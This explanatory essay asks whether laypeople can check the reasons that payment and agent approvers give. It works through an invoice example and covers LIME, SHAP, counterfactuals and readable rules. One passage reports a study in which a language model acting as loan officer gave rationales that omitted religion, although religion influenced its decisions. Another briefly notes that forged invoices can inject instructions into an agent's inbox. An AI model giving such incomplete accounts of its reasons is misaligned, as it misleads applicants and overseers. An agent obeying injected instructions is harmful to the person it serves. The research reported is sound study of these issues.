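# Explainable approvals: can people check the reasons an AI system gives for authorising or declining an action?

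## What an automated approval is and what checking its reason means

An automated approval is a decision by software, called the approver, to allow or stop an action. Approvers rule on card payments, on transactions that a digital wallet is about to sign, and on the use of tools by AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks for someone, such as sending money or changing files. Many approvers also return a rationale, a reason for a person to read, which may be as short as "declined: new payee" or as long as a fluent paragraph on why a transfer looks safe. Whether someone without technical training can check that reason depends a good deal on the type of approver.

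### Three kinds of approver

Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, has a fraud-scoring model called Radar. According to *Risk insights*, a page of Stripe's documentation, Radar evaluates hundreds of risk factors for each payment, using data from millions of businesses, and uses the result to decide when to block a payment or mark it for review. Each payment gets a score from 0 to 100. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as the highest level. Businesses can change these thresholds, according to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, so one business may block a payment that scores 76 while another accepts it.

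Many of these models are large collections of decision trees. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) attributes their popularity to speed and strong performance on large volumes of payments, but notes that their predictions can be hard to interpret. The fraud-detection system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08%, or about 3,400, are fraudulent. It has 200 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, compute the score and produce an explanation. That is too short for a person to read the explanation, so any checking happens afterwards or on the few payments that the system sets aside.

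A rule-based system instead applies written conditions. One ready-made rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* blocks a payment when the card's security code fails the issuer's check, unless Stripe rates the payment as low risk. A rule that includes a score is only partly readable. A customer could follow most of this one on paper, but the exception is harder to follow because it depends on Stripe's risk score.

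The newest kind of approver is a language model that judges another agent's request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and it has to request approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends this request to a separate agent instead of a person. That agent decides whether the action should run and gives its rationale. OpenAI calls it a "reviewer agent", though it does the job of an approver. A reviewer is ordinarily a person who sees the request or the decision and may accept or overrule it.

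### Who receives the reason

When the approver declines a payment, the payer wants to know whether to correct a detail, pay some other way, or complain. In some cases the law gives them a right to an explanation. When an agent is acting for someone, a request waits on their phone before anything happens, and the danger is that they will approve something they would have stopped if they had looked more carefully.

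Another kind of checker is the paid reviewer, typically a fraud analyst with a queue of alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank, for finding money mules, which are accounts that help fraudsters move their takings. A scoring model weighs 280 features of a customer, a feature attribution method gives each feature a share of the score, and a language model turns the shares into a short narrative for the analyst. Analysts said that the narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts, but this doesn't show whether they judged more of the alerts correctly.

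These readers need different things from a reason. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* describes analysts who want the features behind a score, so that they can override it quickly and accurately, and compliance officers who want a log from which they can reconstruct the decision later. The paper also includes customer service staff among the users, and acknowledges that a single usability score for analysts and staff who deal with cardholders hides the differences between them. Analysts and cardholders presumably differ even more. An analyst has seen thousands of alerts and knows what a typical fraud looks like, whereas a cardholder knows only that one payment was declined and whatever the bank chose to tell them.

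### Ana's invoice

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that pays her bills. A plumber's invoice for 480 euros arrives by email, and the assistant asks to pay it. The account number is new and the request comes in at night.

The approver can make two kinds of mistake. It can decline the invoice when it is genuine and the plumber has moved to another bank, or approve it when it is a forgery with a thief's account number on it. The second mistake is a wrong approval, which is an authorised action that the approver should have declined.

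In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) place the authorisation decision at the moment an agent calls an outside tool. They argue that the decision depends on whether the particular action falls within what the person delegated, which a valid login does not settle. Ana told her assistant to pay the plumber, but it is unclear whether that covers paying *this account*. They also note that outsiders can feed an agent instructions through the email inbox it reads, which is how a forged invoice would get in. In their view, a person should be able to trace every consequential action to whoever delegated it, keep it within the limits of that delegation and contest it afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably make all of this possible.

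Suppose the approver declines the request with the rationale "this account is new and the request came at night". The bank's written rule is to decline any night-time transfer of more than 400 euros to a new account. Ana can ask three separate questions about that rationale.

**Are the stated facts true?** Ana can take a minute to compare the account number with the one on last year's invoice. But "new" could mean that she has never paid this account, that no customer of the bank has, or that somebody opened it last week, and she can test only the first of these. A rationale is checkable when the person can test its claims against something other than the approver's word, with no more effort than they are willing to make. By that standard, "you have not paid this account before" is a better rationale than "new account".

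**Do the facts and the rule lead to this decision?** Ana can check this if she has the rule. The account is new, it is night, and 480 is more than 400, so the rule requires a decline. Without the rule, she has two true facts and a verdict but can't work out how one leads to the other. She is in the same position if the approver is a scoring model, because the decision then depends on hundreds of factors and a threshold that somebody else sets. She may well find the decision reasonable, but she can't reproduce it.

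**Was this the reason that produced the decision?** Perhaps the approver declined because the assistant was running on an unfamiliar device, but the rationale mentions only the account and the hour. Those facts could be true, and the rule could support the decision, without explaining why the approver declined. The natural test is to change one thing and try again, such as submitting the same transfer at noon from the same device. Ana has only one payment and can't rerun the approver under controlled conditions. If a rule engine made the decision, its log can record which rule fired, but she would have to trust the log. With a scoring model or a language model, the question is much harder to answer, even for specialists.

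Whether the payment is right depends on whether the plumber changed banks, and none of the three checks establishes that. The rationale may not mention it, since the approver may have no data on it. A decision can pass all three checks and still leave an honest plumber unpaid, if it is a refusal, or send 480 euros to a thief, if it is an approval ("the amount matches earlier jobs, the name matches the invoice"). Ana could find out whether the plumber changed banks by phoning him on a number she already had, because the one on a forged invoice may belong to the forger.

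### Convincing, faithful and correct

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it appears, or how closely it fits human reasoning, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. Plausibility depends on the reader, as in the paper's medical example, where a layperson finds an explanation full of technical terms convincing but a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

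Whether the decision is correct is a third question. "Declined because the account is new" may be a faithful report of why the approver declined, and the decision may still be a mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point about language models, which can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how they reached it. Models can also give a convincing account that leaves out the deciding factor.

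A model's written reasons can leave out something that affected its decision, as a pair of loan applications shows. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, varying one attribute at a time. In their leading example, the two versions have identical finances and differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other. It justified the rejection by treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and the approval by saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that concern. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

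Each rationale reads well by itself, and an applicant who checked the ratio would find it accurate. But on the finances, the two decisions can hardly both be right, and the ratio cannot explain why they differ because it did not change. A single flipped pair could still be chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the evidence comes from the totals. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and where its decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. This is a small effect in an older model on invented applicants, and it is not an error rate for the approvers that banks use. But the difficulty of detecting the problem applies to Ana too. The researchers needed thousands of paired applications to show that the stated reason was incomplete, and a real applicant sees the decision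 on only one application.

### How far agents spend money now

Payments like Ana's are still rare. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, shoppers ordered about $20 million of goods through agents using Link, Stripe's digital wallet, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which cites The New York Times. That is roughly one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same days of 2025. The true share is somewhat higher because Link carries only part of Stripe's agent traffic. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online shopping transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). But Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November.

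In the main consumer products, a person still confirms each purchase. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes an agent filing a spend request, which the user must review before Link releases any payment details. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, the user checks the items, the amount and the card and then confirms, for example with a fingerprint, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). Both companies plan to let users set limits within which an agent can buy with less supervision. Most people are not asking for this yet. In a survey by the identity company Okta, reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it. But if such limits become widely used, software will make more of these decisions, and Ana will more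 often see a payment and the reason for it only after the payment has been made.

Banks have mostly responded by keeping agents out. JPMorgan Chase lets outside agents read some account data but not send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). It also blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, PYMNTS reports, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Bank of America's chief executive wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The article also cautions that reports of agents acting outside their instructions do not establish that unauthorised transfers or losses are widespread.

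Who pays for a mistake is unsettled. Six banks, including ING and NatWest, published principles for agent payments in September, and PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes them admitting that liability is unclear when things go wrong. But Inc. Russia reports that Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November make customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. Under terms like those, Ana could well have to bear the loss of the 480 euros that went to a forger.

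There are four main views on what Ana would need in order to judge. Supporters of post-hoc explanation hold that, once the approver has decided, a separate method can show which inputs counted most or what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Supporters of readable rules want the approver to decide by conditions short enough for Ana to apply herself. Supporters of self-explanation want a language model to state its own reasons in ordinary words. Others doubt that the reason is the right thing to check, and would have Ana check the action itself by comparing the payee and the amount with what she asked for, perhaps using a signed record of her instructions.

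## The case for explaining a decision after it is made

Supporters of post-hoc explanation argue that the models that predict fraud or default most accurately are often too complex for anyone to follow. A bank that replaced them with simpler ones would probably block more honest payments and miss more fraud. But the bank still owes its customers an explanation of its decisions, so supporters would keep the accurate model and use a second method to explain them.

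This idea took its present form in papers published in 2016 and 2017. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method called LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They wanted it to treat any model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so that it would also work on models not yet built. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They argued that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler model to explain it.

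Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made the case from the point of view of the person affected. They doubted that anyone could convey the logic of a network with ten million parameters to a layperson, but thought doing so was mostly unnecessary. People want to understand why they got a decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change next time. They argued that an explanation can serve all three purposes without describing how the model works inside.

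In an early success for the approach, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist ones. The model was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. People don't need technical training to see that this is a bad reason. In the experiments, non-experts given LIME's explanations could also pick which of two models would do better on real-world data. But they were judging whole models, whereas Ana is judging the decision to decline one invoice.

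### How LIME works

Suppose a scoring model, instead of a written rule, decides whether to approve Ana's 480-euro payment. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses only two features, whether the payee is new and whether the request comes at night. It declines any payment that scores 50 or more.

| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 10 | 20 |
| New payee | 30 | **70** |

Ana's invoice scores 70. LIME first makes altered copies of it, such as the same payment by day or the same payment to a known payee. Then it runs each copy through the model and records the score. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Finally it fits a simple model to the scores, usually a sum with a few terms, by choosing the simple model $g$ that minimises

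$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the real model's score for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the simple model's estimate, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight. A cap on the number of terms keeps the result short enough to read. Two features give four possible copies of the payment to score, but with hundreds of features LIME has to draw a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one of their timing tests.

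Suppose the original counts fully, a copy with one change counts half, and the copy with both changes counts a quarter. The best fit then gives 40 points to the new payee and 30 to the hour, and puts Ana's total at about 67. That is close to her actual score but doesn't match it, because a plain sum can't reproduce a score that rises by an extra amount when two features occur together. The points also depend on the weights. If all four versions count equally, the payee gets 35 and the hour 25.

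Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit. If a model behaves irregularly even among cases very similar to the one being explained, there may be no simple explanation that is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. This is a sensible precaution for a specialist, but a customer would have to take another number on trust.

### Dividing up the score

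SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies how to share a joint cost or gain fairly among the players who produced it. In this case the players are the features and they share out the score. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how far the score moves when each one enters. A feature's share is its average movement:

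$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.

Ana's case has two orderings. If the new payee enters first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, which is 20 points. If it enters second, it raises the score from 20 to 70, which is 50 points. Its share is the average, 35 points. The night hour adds 10 points if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so its share is 25.

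The two shares add up to 60, which is exactly the gap between Ana's score of 70 and the starting score of 10. This additivity always holds:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the starting score. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". They also proved that if an explanation is a sum of this kind, and meets two further conditions, the Shapley values are the only possible answer. One condition is that an absent feature gets nothing. The other is that a feature's share never falls when the model changes so as to give that feature at least as much effect as before. LIME with one particular set of weights produces the same values.

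The shares have a precise definition and a proof behind them, which largely explains their popularity. But a sum is an odd way to describe what happened to Ana. The new payee alone adds 20 points and the hour alone adds 10. The other 30 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally. The payee's share of 35 therefore includes 15 points assigned by a convention for dividing an effect that belongs to neither feature alone.

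### The comparison Ana never sees

The proof also doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. Every payment has a payee and an hour, so the method has to substitute other values for them. The calculation above took these values from an ordinary daytime payment to a known payee, which scores 10. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for this version, in which an absent feature takes its value from a chosen comparison case.

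If we compare Ana with a customer who always pays at night, whose usual payment scores 20, there are 50 points to explain. Both payments happen at night, so all 50 points come from the payee. If we instead compare her with a small business that pays new suppliers every day during office hours, the hour accounts for 40 points and the payee for none.

| What the method explains | Comparison payment | New payee | Night hour |
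|---|---|---|---|
| The score of 70 | Known payee, by day (10) | 35 | 25 |
| The score of 70 | Known payee, at night (20) | 50 | 0 |
| The score of 70 | New payee, by day (30) | 0 | 40 |
| The decline itself | Known payee, by day | half | half |

The last row keeps the same comparison but changes what is explained, from the score to the decision. Neither feature alone gets the score to 50, so they contribute equally to the decline, although they contribute unequally to the score. Kumar and Chandran (2021) make the general point in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the shares depend on whether the method explains a probability, the log-odds or the yes-or-no decision.

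All four rows correctly describe the same model and the same invoice. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. They also show that one common version, which averages over similar past cases, can give a share to a feature that the model never uses. When they tried it on a diabetes progression model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, the unused inputs still got shares. A bank using that version might tell Ana that the hour counted against her even though its model ignores the hour.

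In credit scoring, the main reason given for declining an applicant can often change with the choice of applicants used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated loan applicants and compared each declined one with 50 others who had narrowly passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random from those who had narrowly passed, and in the other they chose the 50 most similar to the declined applicant. Switching versions changed the main reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula that generated the data changed it for only about 7%.

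One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit. Compared with the random group, the overdue account was by far the main reason, and the use of credit counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group also had a late payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so heavy use of credit became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Still, the first explanation would lead an applicant to clear the overdue account, while the second would lead them to pay down a card. This choice of comparison group also arises in practice, because US guidance on credit refusals accepts both near-passing applicants and all applicants, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

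Ana can therefore check that she has never paid this account, but she can't check the 35 without the other three scores in the grid and the comparison payment, which the bank hasn't given her.

Even the bank would struggle to work out the exact figure for a realistic model, because the formula needs a score for every combination of features, and hundreds of features produce far too many combinations to compute. Banks therefore have to estimate it. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict the shares directly, which is fast enough for live payments but means that one model's output is explained by the output of another. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value this way against a slower, more careful estimate. The two methods agreed on the most important feature 90% of the time for the best versions and 53% for the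 worst.

### From shares to reason codes

The methods have spread anyway. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe the limited explainability of complex models as a significant challenge for financial institutions and their regulators. Post-hoc methods are the obvious remedy for a bank that wants to keep its model. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a test of LIME and SHAP on a deployed fraud model with working analysts. By 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, called Shapley values the de facto standard for this kind of explanation. The screen in their study, modelled on professional tools, shows the analyst a risk score, a bar chart of the shares, and a few reasons in words.

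Those worded reasons are called reason codes, and they are usually the only part a customer could see. The software ranks the features by their share, keeps the top few, and replaces each with a stock phrase. Ana's 35 and 25 would become "new payee; unusual time".

The list of reasons leaves out the numbers and the comparison that produced them. It also leaves out any features that counted in Ana's favour and any that fell just below the cutoff. Most importantly in her case, it doesn't show that the problem was the combination. The two phrases look like separate faults, each bad enough to mention, but the model would have accepted a new payee by day or a familiar one at night.

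Choosing the phrase also takes judgement. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate one share for all the figures on revolving credit (card balances, limits and the proportion in use) because these figures depend on each other. If that share is the largest, somebody still has to decide whether to tell the applicant that their balance is too high, their limit is too low, or they are using too much of their limit.

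The reason a customer is given for a decline may sometimes have little to do with the model. Mastercard's *Explainable AI*, which promotes the company's own fraud models, describes a parent whose card is declined at a late-night pharmacy while they are buying medicine for a sick child. Nobody can tell them why until the bank opens in the morning. Mastercard executive Amyn Dhala says "insufficient funds" is among the most common reasons given for a decline, even when it may not be the real one. The company's solution is to attach reason codes to every fraud score, on a scale from 0 to 999. That would be an improvement, because a parent who is told only "insufficient funds" could check their balance and find that the reason was false, but would still not know why the card was declined.

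A newer option is to have a language model write the reason. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the three features with the largest SHAP values, the person's own data, the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal and, where possible, the typical values among people who were accepted. The language model turns this into an explanation for that person. In principle, the explanation could include some of what reason codes leave out, such as "compared with customers who usually pay by day", or that two features mattered only together. But the prompt has to contain that information, and a list of SHAP values does not show how much of each value came from features acting in combination. The customer is also reading a language model's description of SHAP's estimate of what the decision system did.

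### The smallest change that flips the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem of dividing up the score by describing a similar case in which the decision would have been different. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

Finding that case is an optimisation problem. For Ana, it is to find the altered payment $x'$ that is as close as possible to her real payment $x$ and scores below 50:

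$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<50$$

Wachter and colleagues solve a version of this that aims for a target score $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the original. In practice, $\lambda$ is raised repeatedly until the score is close enough to the target.

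The results depend heavily on the choice of distance $d$. They tested several distances on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a distance based on squared changes, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the students' real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. They got more usable answers by dividing each absolute change by how much that feature normally varies, then adding up the results. This distance tends to change only one or two features. The student who had needed an 8.4 now needed only a higher exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3, to get an average prediction.

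For the two black students in the example, the search changed their race to white as well. This showed that the prediction depended on race, which no applicant could have found by looking at their own result. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual doesn't mention it, because each counterfactual shows only some of what the decision depends on.

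Ana has two counterfactuals, and either single change would get the payment through. The same invoice would score 30 if paid by day, or 20 if paid to a known payee at the same hour. The bank could give her both, since Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals when they differ in usefulness. Ana can wait until morning to pay, but she can't make the payee a known one tonight.

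They also want counterfactuals for favourable decisions, where Ana has more to lose. If the assistant had sent the invoice at noon, the approver would have accepted it with a score of 30. Ana would at least have learned from "Approved; at night we would have declined this" that a new payee was not enough to stop a daytime payment.

### Asking again

Counterfactuals are this view's best answer to the complaint that Ana can't check the 35. "By day we would have accepted this payment" is a prediction about what the approver will do, and she can test it by resending the invoice at noon, without knowing anything about Shapley values or comparison cases.

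If the approver accepts the second attempt, the prediction was right, though the hour may not be the only factor that mattered, since a more familiar device might also have changed the decision. If the approver declines again, either the explanation was wrong or something else has changed. For example, the first refusal might count against her, or the bank might have updated the model overnight. The test is imperfect, but it doesn't require her to take the bank's word.

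But when Ana asks again, she is requesting a real payment. If the invoice is a forgery, a successful test sends 480 euros to the forger. She would have to phone the plumber first, and after that call she would need the explanation much less. A trial run, in which the bank says what it would decide without moving any money, would be safer.

A bank has good reason to refuse that. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that organisations want to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to stop people from gaming the system. They see it as an advantage that counterfactuals reveal so little, but even a little can be enough for fraud. "Send it by day" is as useful to the forger as it is to Ana, and somebody with unlimited trial runs could map the approver's weak spots as LIME does, by changing one thing at a time and recording the answers. Ana's assistant could cause trouble without any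 bad intent, because software whose job is to get bills paid might read the refusal and try again at noon.

Loans are different because the applicant usually has to change something real. A person who raises their income from £30,000 to £45,000 probably is a safer borrower, and the lender can ask for payslips, so telling people about the threshold does little harm. But an applicant might need years to test the explanation by raising their income and reapplying, and by then the lender may be using another model. A fraudster, by contrast, can submit a forged invoice at noon instead of midnight with no effort, and the invoice is still forged. So the counterfactuals that a customer could test quickly tend to be those a bank has most reason to keep secret.

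The exceptions are changes that are easy for the customer and hard for a thief. If the approver takes confirmations into account, the bank can tell Ana that the payment will go through once she confirms the account number from her registered phone. Knowing this doesn't help a forger who can only send emails to her assistant, and Ana can test whether it is true within a minute.

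## The case for decision rules people can read

With post-hoc explanation, Ana has to rely on both the model that declined her payment and the separate software that explains the decision. Supporters of readable rules want the model to be simple enough to follow, so that she doesn't need the explanation software. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that a separate explanation can't agree with a complex model everywhere. If it did, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a customer can't tell whether theirs is correct. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can give the wrong reason. Models that predict reoffending often use age and criminal record,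 which are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions and still wrongly give race as the reason for a prediction about a defendant.

The two-feature scoring model in Ana's case distinguishes four kinds of payment and declines only one, a payment to a new payee at night. The rule "Decline if the payee is new and it is night" gives the same four decisions, so the bank could use it instead of the scores. A model with hundreds of features is unlikely to reduce to such a simple rule.

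Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS used Florida data to produce a list of three rules with similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the 130-item COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

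CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be included. That setting would be useless for card fraud at the 0.08% rate mentioned earlier, because a list that approved everything would be wrong only 0.08% of the time. A bank would need a much smaller penalty, or would have to weight a missed fraud far more heavily than a false alarm, and either change would tend to make the list longer.

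### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that accuracy does not always require complexity, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that this is because many of these problems are noisy, meaning that identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two night-time payments of 480 euros to new accounts may look the same to a bank, though one goes to a plumber and the other to a thief. No model can separate them using those data, and a complex model fitted to separate them will tend to learn chance patterns in its training data. Many different models then turn out to be about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple, by which Rudin means small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

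Most of the recent tests use a readable model called an explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It adds up points for each feature and for some pairs of features. Ana's score of 70 could be written as 10 to start with, 20 for the new payee, 10 for the hour and 30 for the combination. SHAP had to split those 30 points between the two features, but an EBM lists them separately.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable models with seven commonly used ones on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In a test on heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and 0.8439 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, like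 the models many banks use.

Larger comparisons are less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The best EBM entry has 1292 points and LightGBM, another tree model, has 1532. That gap implies that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. Because rankings can exaggerate small differences, it also helps to compare errors. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's, but only 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

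*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) gives average accuracy on four collections of datasets. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that learns in advance how to make predictions from tables and then needs only some examples from a new table.

| Accuracy, % | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
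|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three collections, but trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. These tests used at most 1,600 training rows, so they provide little evidence about performance at a bank with millions of payments. The newest opaque models have moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version beats every model outside its own family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems is now harder to defend.

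Eisenberg and colleagues also propose a compromise. Their method uses TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to a new one, then fits a simple weighted sum for the new case. The method scores within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. But every customer gets a different sum, and a feature with no weight in the sum may still have affected which past cases the method chose. Ana could therefore check the addition without knowing why those weights applied to her.

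Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, tested an EBM and the tree model XGBoost on card fraud. Their reported rates imply that the EBM caught 83 of 110 frauds with one false alarm, and XGBoost caught 81 with two. A difference of two frauds is too small to show more than parity. The data also show that a model labelled "readable" may not give reasons people can understand. To protect privacy, 28 of the 30 inputs are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, with names like V14, so nobody could tell a cardholder why the model flagged a transaction.

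An ordinary decision tree, which Ana could more easily follow by hand, caught 78 of the frauds but raised 38 false alarms. Rudin argues that ordinary trees do badly because the usual methods build them one split at a time, and that searching for the best whole tree works better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of tree on 79 yes-or-no problems and found that the optimised trees were much smaller but very slightly less accurate. So there is decent evidence that a model an analyst can read will match the tree models that banks use, but much less evidence that a list short enough for a customer to read will do so.

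If the complex model is better, a bank can argue that it owes its customers the better protection. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a similar argument about medicine, that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's proposed mandate allows for this, because it would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to publish the accuracy of the readable alternative, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justified using a black box.

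### Ana's payment under a rule

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with one published rule that declines a payment if the payee is new and the request is made between midnight and six in the morning. Ana's assistant made its request at two. She can confirm the time and, if "new" means new to her, that the payee is new. With the rule in front of her, she can then check in a few seconds that those facts lead to a decline.

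The third check also becomes easy, because if this is the bank's only rule, the bank could not have used any other reason. Ana still has to trust that the bank runs the rule it publishes. But one declined payment at noon would prove that it doesn't, whereas the loan experiment described earlier needed thousands of paired applications to reveal an unstated reason.

The bank's rule may still be a bad one. It stops an honest plumber's invoice because the assistant processed it overnight, and lets a forged one through at lunchtime. But anyone who reads the rule can see these faults. They can also see that it doesn't depend on whether the plumber changed banks, so Ana knows she still has to phone him. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, since many judges may not know that it takes no account of how serious the current charge is.

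### Who gets to see the rule

Most approvers use more than one rule, so people also need to know which one determined the outcome. Companies that hold crypto assets often use a policy engine, which compares each transaction with an ordered list of rules. Fordefi's *Understand Policy Decisions* describes one that checks the rules from the top and applies the first whose conditions all match. An explanation screen then labels every rule as matched, unmatched, skipped because an earlier rule had already matched, or indeterminate, for example because a price was unavailable. The screen also shows the exact values the engine used, such as the recipient and the amount. Users can see the same screen before a transaction, which gives them a kind of trial run that a bank has reason to refuse its customers.

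An administrator can do all three checks from this screen by comparing the values with the original order, applying the rule by hand, and confirming that no earlier rule matched. A trader whose transaction was blocked can't see any of this and can only send a link to an administrator, who has to open it on a desktop computer. If somebody has edited the policy since the decision was made, the current rules may no longer explain it.

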